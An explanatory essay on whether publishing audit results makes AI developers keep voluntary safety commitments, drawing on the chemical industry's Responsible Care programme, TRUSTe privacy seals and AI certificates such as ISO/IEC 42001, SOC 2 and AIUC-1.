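# Publishing audit results as a way to enforce voluntary AI safety commitments

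## How publishing an audit result is meant to change a company's conduct

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. The companies that build the most capable AI models have promised governments and the public to manage those models' risks, and a White House accord of September 2026 added that outside auditors will check how they do so. A company that breaks such a promise faces no formal penalty.

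Publishing audit results is the usual substitute for legal enforcement of voluntary commitments. An outsider checks whether the company kept its promise, and customers, investors, staff and officials can see the result. If the result is bad, they may treat the company worse, and the prospect of this reputational penalty gives it a reason to keep the promise. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that because audits and certificates are usually public, they give AI companies an incentive to improve their practices and earn trust. Governments have used disclosure as a policy tool since at least the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, according to Weil, Graham and Fung's *Targeting Transparency* (2013).

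### What an audit puts on the record

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, promises that no model will go to customers until its safety team has tested whether the model helps with cyberattacks and has signed a release form. That is the commitment. Larkfield hires an outside firm to compare the forms with the launch dates of the four models it launched between January and June. This check is an audit, because the outsider measures Larkfield's practice against a stated criterion: signature before launch. If the firm gave its own judgement of how dangerous the models were, with no fixed criterion to hold them to, "assessment" would be the better word. (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "assessment" for the whole family, audits included.)

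The audit's scope was four customer launches over six months. It did not cover models that Larkfield uses only in-house. It also did not assess the quality of the tests, so a launch could have a signed form even if its tests were poor.

The auditor's finding is that Larkfield released one of the four models two days before anyone signed its form. The scheme's rules allow one lapse, so Larkfield gets its certificate and the scheme's website lists it as certified. That listing is its certification status, which shows whether a company holds, has lost or never held a certificate, but not why. Larkfield also publishes a company response, which says that by September its launch software will block any model without a signature, but that it will not extend the rule to in-house models.

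Publishing the finding and the response lets readers know about the late signature and come back in September to ask about the software, whereas the certification status alone would leave them thinking all went well. How much of this reaches the public depends partly on Larkfield, whose contract may let it remove material from the report before publication. Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders get summarised or redacted reports while boards, executives and in some cases regulators get the full text. They also observe that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on inside information, so a company has some control over the publicity meant to discipline it.

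### From the report to the company and back

For the late signature to change Larkfield's conduct, the audit finding has to be published. Someone has to read it, understand it and be able to compare it with the results of Larkfield's rivals. That person has to care and be able to act on it, for example by buying from another company. Larkfield then has to notice the lost sale and connect it with the audit. Finally, it has to respond by testing its models on time rather than by improving its publicity.

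Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call this loop the "action cycle". They studied eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international, and focused on eight of the American ones. The information had become deeply embedded in the decisions of both readers and companies in only two of the eight, corporate financial reporting and restaurant hygiene grades.

The other six show where the process tends to fail. American employers must post data sheets on the hazardous chemicals in a workplace, but one study found that workers understood only about 60 per cent of what the sheets contained. Those who did understand often could not act, because it is hard to change jobs or persuade a manager to change chemicals. Factories reported their toxic releases in pounds, which journalists treated as a ranking of danger. The resulting headlines about the "worst" polluters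 encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their releases instead of toxicity or exposure. Audits of AI developers could mislead in a similar way. If one developer's audit covers four launches and a rival's covers the whole company, the narrower audit will probably find fewer problems and make its developer look better.

A company may also misread the public's response to a disclosure, or give the published data little attention. A food manufacturer may blame falling cereal sales on a competitor's advertising when shoppers are reading the sugar content. Fung and colleagues write that banks required to publish their mortgage lending by race and income gave the pattern little attention day to day, but became highly sensitive to it when they wanted to merge, because they had to show that they met community lending requirements. Hardly any mortgage applicants had looked at the data, but community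 groups and regulators had, and they had leverage over banks seeking to merge. Which audiences have comparable leverage over an AI developer is a separate question.

Publishing an audit result is meant to change a company's conduct through a chain of eight steps. The result must be published, read, understood, compared, cared about and acted on, and the company must then notice the reaction and respond with an improvement. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening, a figure invented for illustration, and the steps were independent, the whole chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher in general, because the steps are not independent. A reader who cares will work harder to understand the result, and one large customer can have more influence than ten thousand casual readers.

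Companies also sometimes act before any reader does. Weil and colleagues cite research showing that some chemical companies cut toxic pollution before the press and public had responded to newly required disclosures, and that water agencies acted early in similar ways. Some executives said that having to sign their company's pollution report made them focus on the total for the first time. Counting a report's readers can therefore understate the effect of publishing it. But a company has less reason to act early if it learns over several years that nobody acts on its reports.

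All of this evidence comes from disclosure that governments require. Unlike a chemical plant under such a requirement, a company can stay out of a voluntary scheme, negotiate its scope, or leave.

### Three grades of voluntary programme

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members do more than the law requires, at some cost, and in return they alone may use the club's good name. The weakness is that a company can shirk, using the name without doing the work. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) lists the "swords" a club can use against shirkers: outside audits, disclosure of information, and sanctions. *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (Prakash and Potoski) specifies that members must disclose their audit findings.

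There are three grades of voluntary programme, each adding a mechanism to the one before. In the weakest, outsiders audit the members and the public sees a certificate at most. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their environmental impact, as a programme of this kind. In the middle grade, the public also sees the findings, so customers and others can punish members that break their commitments, even though the programme itself does not. In the strongest, the programme also imposes sanctions, such as suspension or expulsion.

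Some scholars doubt that voluntary programmes need monitoring and sanctions, because they expect shared norms and peer pressure to keep members honest. Potoski and Prakash regard this as an empirical question. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a 2014 conference paper comparing the rules of more than 400 programmes, supports enforcement, arguing that weak monitoring lets members shirk even where a programme's standards are strong. But stricter enforcement makes a programme more expensive to run, and a more demanding programme may attract fewer members. Outsiders may also penalise companies for staying out without rewarding them for joining, in which case membership is just another business expense.

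### Fix, bear, leave or game

Larkfield's testing is running late because its safety team is too small. The company has four options. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

Suppose an audit finds that a company tests its models too late. The company can hire more testers, at a cost of 10. It can accept the bad result, and if there is a 5 per cent chance that readers act on it and cause a loss of 60, the expected cost is 3. It can leave the scheme, which will bring awkward questions and a few lost contracts, at a cost of 8. Or it can game the audit by having the safety team sign a stack of blank forms in advance, so that every model has a signature before launch but testing still happens as late as before. The paperwork costs 2. There is also a 5 per cent chance that someone exposes the trick, which would make the news even if ordinary audit results don't. Exposure would cost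 80, so the risk adds 4 and brings the expected cost of gaming to 6.

Larkfield will fix its testing only if the cost of doing so, 10, is less than each of the other three figures. At the start, it is the highest of the four, and accepting the bad result costs the least. Each step in the table adds one change to the earlier ones.

| What changes | Fix | Bear | Leave | Game | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
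| Starting point: few people act on the result | 10 | 3 | 8 | 6 | Bear |
| A large customer starts reading results (chance of loss rises to 50%) | 10 | 30 | 8 | 6 | Game |
| The auditor checks forms against test records (chance of exposure rises to 20%) | 10 | 30 | 8 | 18 | Leave |
| Customers refuse to buy from companies outside the scheme | 10 | 30 | 25 | 18 | Fix |

In the second row, publicity hurts Larkfield ten times as much, but the testing is no better because Larkfield has moved from ignoring the result to faking it. When the auditor makes faking risky, Larkfield walks out. It hires the testers only when walking out is expensive too. With these numbers, all three changes have to be in place, which matters more than their order. If the fix cost 2 instead of 10, Larkfield would choose it in every row.

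Organizations sometimes game published results. Fung and colleagues describe companies that achieved "paper reductions" in pollution by changing how they estimated it, and hospitals that may protect their results by avoiding the patients who are hardest to treat.

How much a company loses by leaving depends on how outsiders interpret its absence from the list. One theory, called unravelling, predicts that all but the worst companies will disclose, because readers assume the worst about those that don't. Departing members may also lose what they spent on joining. Setting up the management system that ISO 14001 requires and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, according to a source cited in Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*.

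But making a scheme too painful to leave can deter companies from joining. Potoski and Prakash point out that companies may fear the sponsor will tighten the rules once leaving would hurt them too much. Companies may also stay away because an audit can turn up breaches of the law that a regulator then punishes. Audits that provide more confidence also cost more. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some AI developers accept them, the responsible ones will bear the expense while the public remains exposed to the rest.

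### What counts as success

Publishing an audit result succeeds only if it improves the company's conduct. If Larkfield responds by signing more forms but tests no better, publication has affected the company without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues illustrate this distinction with a shopper who reads a nutrition label, switches to a biscuit with less sugar but more saturated fat, and ends up no healthier.

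It is also hard to know whether publication caused an improvement, because some kinds of company are more likely to join than others, a problem called self-selection. For example, a developer that saves money by testing early, because it catches expensive faults before customers do, would test on time without an audit. It can join without fear and get a clean report. A scheme full of such companies looks excellent next to the companies outside it, but may not have changed any member's conduct. The companies that join needn't be the best ones, however. Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 appealed more to companies in the middle of the range than to environmental leaders or laggards.

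Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members proves little by itself, because whatever leads a facility to join may also lead it to behave better. A study needs to estimate how the members would have behaved had they not joined. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash tried to do this for about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, adjusting for each facility's past record and for the possibility that its reasons for joining also improved its behaviour. They found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 complied with government regulations better than they would have without joining. This is decent evidence that a voluntary programme can change conduct, although statistical controls can't fully rule out other causes, such as a new plant manager who both joins the programme and improves compliance. The study doesn't show whether publishing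 audit results changes conduct, because ISO 14001 doesn't require certified facilities to publish their audit findings.

To measure the effect of publication alone, a researcher has to keep the auditing the same and vary only what becomes public. One way is to audit every company and publish the results for a randomly chosen half. Another is to follow a scheme before and after it starts or stops publishing, while the audits continue unchanged, and compare its members with similar companies whose results stayed private throughout. The researcher also has to track companies that leave the scheme. If the worst members quit when publication begins, the average result of the remaining members rises even if no company has improved.

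Conduct should also be measured by something outside the audit, because companies have a reason to game the audit's own measure. At Larkfield, that would mean looking at when the tests took place and how good they were, and not counting the signed forms.

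## The chemical industry's Responsible Care pledge

Responsible Care is a voluntary programme in which chemical companies promise to manage the risks that their plants and products pose to people and the environment. The US industry adopted it in 1989, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to a case study by Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004). The American programme is a good test of a voluntary commitment because US law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners had joined. Researchers could therefore measure members' conduct without relying on the programme's own records.

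### What members promised and who could check

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The whole industry's reputation suffered. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant tended to distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's failures also hurt the reputations of competitors with good records.

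In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members, who produced most of the industry's output, signed up to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but set no required level of performance. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing" reductions in waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

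Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form before it went to the trade association, which was run by the member's competitors. *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash 2002) traces who saw the results. At first, only a consultant, who combined the figures for the whole membership, knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the association's board began giving the names of laggards to one of its own committees. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send the ranking only to members. Companies could also volunteer for a visit by a team of industry managers and outsiders, but the company owned the team's report and chose who read it. The main public disclosure requirement came in 1998, when each member had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress.

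*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) recounts that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer and environmental organisation, called 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. About 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question, or roughly one in ten of the facilities called. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the information.

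In its first years, Responsible Care did not require outside audits, so it ranked below even the weakest of the three grades of voluntary programme. The association never expelled a member for failing to carry out the codes, and one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nash did hear, however, that some companies resigned under pressure to improve.

### Did members clean up faster than non-members?

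King and Lenox took their emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, the US Environmental Protection Agency's public register of toxic releases from individual plants, which has data from 1987 onward. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those companies were members of Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

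Pounds emitted are a poor measure of danger, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions.

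The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. They also polluted more than expected for their size and sector. The heavier polluters may have joined because they had the most to learn, or because they most needed protection from criticism.

After 1990 members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, to remove fixed differences between companies, the estimate was still in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, partly because the method could use only the few companies that joined or left during the period. A separate comparison with the years before the pledge gives stronger evidence. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by less than 2. However, the baseline is only three years long,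 and members may have appeared to pollute more at the start simply because they reported more carefully. The safest reading is that King and Lenox found no sign that the pledge reduced pollution, and weaker signs that it slowed the reduction.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the self-selection problem needed a better answer, partly because it can also make a programme look worse than it is if the companies that join are those that find it hardest to cut pollution. They looked for factors that push a company towards joining but have no direct effect on the plant under study. For example, if local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, because membership covers the whole company. New Jersey politics should not otherwise affect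 the Louisiana plant's emissions, so if those emissions change with pressure elsewhere in the company, membership is the likely cause. The other factors they used were whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

A 2013 study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of normal progress. The method assumes that a company like Dow learns nothing from cleaning up one plant that it can use at another, which seems a strong assumption when the plants share an engineering department. But shared know-how should make members look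 cleaner, so it is unlikely to explain the finding that they polluted more.

The pledge also covered accidents, where its record is better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to the same years and found fewer accidents at members' plants. Both results can be true, because companies have more reason of their own to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. An explosion injures a company's own staff and wrecks its equipment, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions.

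### Outside certification from 2005

By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had several reasons to tighten the programme. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered about 75 per cent of what Responsible Care had originally asked for, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Membership therefore no longer set a company apart. Customers also wanted more. Ford and General Motors had announced in 1999 that their main suppliers must be certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and Nash reports that Ford doubted the association's own checks. King and Lenox's findings were also embarrassing. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King writes that the industry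 resisted the research at first, then changed the programme's leadership and brought in outside verification and a system for disciplining members. When the Duke Chronicle asked about the research for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a vice president of the programme replied by listing the reforms.

From 2005 every member had to hire an independent, accredited firm to audit its headquarters and plants. All members had to finish their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. The auditors certified that a company had a management system, meaning procedures for setting environmental and safety goals and checking progress towards them, but did not certify any level of emissions. The Council also required members to publish their own environmental data on its website, so a reader could see that a member was certified and how much it emitted, but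 not what the auditor had found.

In the final version of their study, Vidovic and colleagues (2019) compared the emissions of 821 plants before and after the change, using non-member plants as a comparison group. They found no discernible average effect. Li and colleagues did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect either. They suggest that members had their own reasons to prevent accidents, so the certificate added little.

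Studies of ISO 14001, on which the Council modelled its certification, have been more favourable to outside audits, including Potoski and Prakash's study. This may be because facilities mostly choose ISO 14001 for themselves, whereas the Council imposed certification on all its existing members. Responsible Care is therefore arguably the better guide to how audits affect companies that did not ask for them. King's article is more optimistic and cites a 2005 paper he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which links membership to management systems that reduce toxic waste. But that paper appeared in the year certification became compulsory, too early to measure the effect of certification.

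### Emissions data that were already public

Throughout Responsible Care's early years, anyone could look up the emissions from a member's plants in the Toxics Release Inventory, but this did not push members to keep pace with non-members. That complicates one possible explanation for why members did no better than other companies, which is that nobody outside the association could see how a member was doing on the codes.

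One reason is that the figures were hard to compare. King and Lenox had to buy employee numbers from a commercial database because the Inventory did not show how much a plant produced. They also had to write a program to match the two sets of records, since plants often gave the wrong identification number. A resident or a local reporter would not have done this. Even a careful reader could not have caught a member breaking its promise, because the promise set no numerical target. If a plant's releases rose by a tenth in one year, its owner could still say that it was working on "ongoing" reductions.

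Membership may also have reduced public scrutiny of members. King and Lenox describe the programme as a potential "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders spot the bad ones. A shared code makes companies look alike, and after an accident a member can say that it was following accepted practice.

The Inventory may still have reduced emissions. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, and Weil and colleagues' evidence that some chemical companies acted before the public did suggests that disclosure may have caused part of the drop. Because members and non-members both had to report, comparing them can't show any effect the Inventory had on both groups. The comparison does show that public data didn't get members to do more than non-members, even though members had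 promised more.

Information had more effect when it went to customers who had the power to use it. Responsible Care members were told to check the companies that distributed their chemicals. According to Nash, the distributors' association made outside audits compulsory in 1998 and expelled nine members for refusing them. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for more detailed inspections of individual distributors and used the reports to decide which ones to do business with. Hardly any of this was public, and the distributors' association would not even name the companies it had expelled.

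### Protecting the industry's reputation

Defenders can reply that such programmes were never meant only to cut each member's pollution. If the public cannot tell chemical companies apart, an accident at one hurts them all, and a joint programme can protect their shared reputation. Barnett and King (2008) tested this in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, using 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal. They measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the five days after each accident, compared with what the wider market would predict.

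Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent that the company at fault typically lost over the whole period. After 1989 the loss to others was negligible. Barnett and King found that the time elapsed since Bhopal did not explain this change. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at member companies, which did less damage to the rest of the industry than before. When another company had the accident, members were no better protected than non-members. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) likewise concludes that companies took part to maintain a benefit shared by the whole industry, rather than to gain an advantage reserved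 for members.

Barnett and King think the benefit came from communication. The programme required members to reach out to local officials, and members gave thousands of plant tours, so an accident came as less of a shock. Barnett and King did not measure the communication, and they relied on earlier findings that members performed no better than other companies. Those findings were mostly about pollution, but investors were reacting to accidents, and the later research suggests that members had fewer of those. Investors may have worried less partly because of the communication and partly because members were in fact safer.

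If the programme protected members' reputations mainly through talk, the case for relying on reputation to enforce a promise is weaker. Companies whose shares fall whenever a competitor has an accident have good reason to press that competitor to be careful. Once the programme had removed those losses, members no longer had that reason, even though their pollution was no lower. Executives who want to protect a shared reputation also have little to gain from publishing audit findings company by company, because those findings would help outsiders to tell the companies apart. AI developers may have the same incentives if the public comes to see them as one industry, and outsiders would find their conduct harder to check than that of chemical companies. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to report anything as detailed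 as the Inventory.

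## Certificates published without findings, from web privacy seals to AI

Many early websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified privacy practices. Users could see that a company had passed but not what the certifier had found, as was true for outsiders looking at a Responsible Care certificate. Most certificates that AI developers hold today are also published without findings. The TRUSTe case is better documented because a researcher found a way to check the certified sites without using TRUSTe's records.

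### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe started in 1997 as a non-profit, and its founders included companies that wanted to avoid federal rules on online privacy. The websites it certified paid up to $7,999 a year and could show its seal, typically on the pages where visitors registered or paid. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

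*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman 2009) describes how little TRUSTe checked. A site had to disclose what personal data it collected and how it used them, certify its own practices, and accept user complaints sent through TRUSTe. At first, a site needed only a privacy policy, whatever the policy contained. TRUSTe had no rule against offering downloads that carried spyware or sending registered users hundreds of emails a week.

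The public saw the seal, the list of members, and TRUSTe's reports on complaints. TRUSTe decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. It revoked two certifications in its first ten years. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet after users complained, and cleared the company. Litigation by the New York Attorney General later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

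### Were the certified sites safer?

Edelman, who worked at Harvard Business School, asked whether a seal should make visitors trust a site more. By Bayes' rule, it should only if trustworthy sites carry the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do. To identify trustworthy sites, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program it could download on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

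Edelman compared the ratings of about half a million popular sites with the member lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. BBBOnLine was a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, a network of local organizations that handle complaints against businesses. A journal published a later version of the study as *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
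|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites carried the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. The gap remained when Edelman adjusted for a site's traffic and whether its address was .com or .org. It also remained, though the evidence was weaker, among sites with forms or downloads, which can fail automated tests in more ways.

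TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool, not an authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had named had left the programme and that a database error had put a third site on the member list. Removing all four from the count would still leave about 5 per cent of the certified sites untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

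The more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could flood its users with email and still obey TRUSTe's rules, so the 5.4 per cent is not a count of sites that broke their promises to TRUSTe. Edelman's answer is that visitors don't know the rules and take a seal as a sign of decent business practice. That seems right about how the public understood the seal.

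### Why weak sites got certified

A seal may bring many registrations to a site that visitors have reason to doubt, but it does little for a site that everyone already trusts. Since both pay the same fee, doubtful sites have the strongest reason to apply if the certifier checks little. TRUSTe's membership over time fits this pattern of adverse selection. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among its 61 members in July 1998, but they made up 1.8 per cent of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures assume that a site's behaviour had not changed since it joined, because Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years.

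Edelman suggests that many visitors are slow to learn to ignore an unreliable seal, or never learn, so the reputation of good early members can benefit worse later ones for years. If visitors did learn, nobody would pay for the seal.

TRUSTe also had little reason to turn applicants away. It earned a fee only for sites it certified, and tougher rules would have reduced renewals. Edelman cites theoretical work predicting that a certifier will usually prefer to reveal only whether a client meets a minimum standard. Esther Dyson, one of TRUSTe's founders, said that it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations.

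Payment by the audited company can't be the whole explanation, though, because BBBOnLine's members paid it nearly as much, up to $7,000 a year, and it did better. It checked more about each applicant, which had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. The evaluators worked near the companies they judged.

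BBBOnLine's advantage is less certain than TRUSTe's failure. It rests on three untrustworthy sites out of 287, and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, those with the BBBOnLine seal were estimated to be less trustworthy than others, but that difference was not significant either. Thorough checking was also slow. When Edelman was writing, BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new ones. The Bureau's less demanding Reliability seal had some 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

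In November 2014 the FTC settled charges that TRUSTe had deceived consumers. TRUSTe's website said that it recertified every member each year, but the agency alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The agency also alleged that TRUSTe had let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. Once the order became final, each violation could cost it up to $16,000.

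Visitors could not have noticed the missing checks, because the seal looked the same without them. An FTC post about the case observed that people rely on seals because they can't test a site's privacy practices themselves. TRUSTe was penalized under a law against deception, which applied because the company had published a specific statement about how often it checked sites. AI certifiers that publish their audit schedules take on the same legal risk, which is a reason to want the schedules published.

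### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate AI developers cite most prominently is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the way a company assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, documents decisions, monitors performance and responds to problems. A certificate means that an auditor found such a system in place within a stated scope, not that the company's models passed a safety test or that the risks it accepted were small.

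Standards bodies write the standard but don't inspect anyone. Private certification firms do the audits and issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the firms. In the United States, Schellman was the first audit firm that the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited for ISO 42001. In Britain, the UK Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026. According to *ISO 42001:2023*, a page by the software company Salesforce about its own certificate, certificates last three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit each year.

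Accreditation is the system's main answer to the problem of companies paying their own auditors. According to an accreditation certificate from IAS (2026), one of the accrediting bodies, the accreditor reviews the certifier's management and access to expertise. The accreditor also watches the certifier at work on a client's premises. A companion standard published in 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for firms that certify AI management systems. The Indian accreditation board's checklist for that standard, NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), lists a certifier's finances, contracts and sales commissions among possible threats to its impartiality. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, but the accreditor can withdraw the certifier's accreditation.

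The design closely resembles that of ISO 14001, which improved facilities' compliance with the law in Potoski and Prakash's study, so TRUSTe's case does not show that every certificate without findings is worthless. An auditor who visits and asks for evidence does more than TRUSTe did. However, a test like Edelman's would be hard to repeat for AI developers because there are few large ones, and if most of them hold the certificate, few are left to compare them with.

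An article by Anda Bologa for CEPA, a policy think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI as holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's inclusion is doubtful. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, shows which of its products fall within the scope of a SOC 2 report and two ISO standards on security and privacy, but does not include ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* does not list it either. OpenAI may have gained the certificate after it last updated those pages, or the article may be mistaken. Either way, readers can have trouble finding out even whether a company is certified.

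Certificates also vary in scope. One of Microsoft's covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, while its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is certified separately. A reader who knows only that "Microsoft is certified" can't tell whether an auditor looked at the product they use.

### What a reader can conclude from Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry in a public registry that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, runs for cloud and AI companies. *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the company's name, the standard's name and a one-sentence description of it, and the date of the entry, 21 October 2025. Anthropic's announcement adds that Schellman issued the certificate and that the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman.

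A reader can reasonably conclude from these two pages that an accredited outside firm examined Anthropic's system for managing AI risks and decided that it met the standard. Anthropic therefore probably has at least some procedure for assessing risks and someone responsible for them.

The entry does not show which products or teams the auditor examined, how many problems it found, or whether a surveillance audit has taken place since. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and sends users of the free and personal versions to another page. The registry date records when someone created or renewed the entry, which may not be when Schellman finished its audit. On these points, a reader in 2026 is not much better informed than someone looking at a TRUSTe seal was in 2010.

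Readers could also wrongly take the certificate as evidence that Anthropic is keeping its more ambitious promises. The announcement presents it as building on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will handle the dangers of more capable models. But Schellman certified the management system against ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't include the policy's testing requirements. Anthropic could release a model before finishing a test that its policy required and still hold a valid certificate.

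Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search for valid certificates by company, number or standard. People can also request copies of Anthropic's compliance documents through its trust portal. Someone who obtains a certificate should be able to see its scope, but the auditor's findings would be in a separate report.

### SOC 2 reports, which customers read in confidence

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. The criteria come from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and cover areas such as security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. The most useful kind, Type 2, tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The report describes the controls, the auditor's tests and any failures, so it includes the findings that an ISO certificate leaves out.

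The public doesn't normally see SOC 2 reports. OpenAI's latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and is available only to users logged in to its trust portal. Its certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, a security standard, is public. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* (2025), a page where Salesforce passes on an earlier OpenAI report, includes confidentiality terms that OpenAI can enforce. A customer who found something alarming in the report could stop buying from OpenAI, but would take a legal risk by telling anyone else why.

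SOC 2 also has a narrower scope than AI safety. A bank can use a SOC 2 report to check whether OpenAI protects the documents its staff upload, but not whether a model will help a stranger attack the bank. The AICPA is reviewing the criteria. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reported the start of a consultation in October, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

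### AIUC-1 and the certifier that sells insurance

AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by, for example, changing an account or writing code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Unlike with ISO/IEC 42001, certification involves testing the product. According to Sensiba (2026), an accredited audit firm for AIUC-1, the auditor reviews code, settings and logs, while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. When KPMG announced its own certificate, it named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. Most of these holders sell AI products to businesses.

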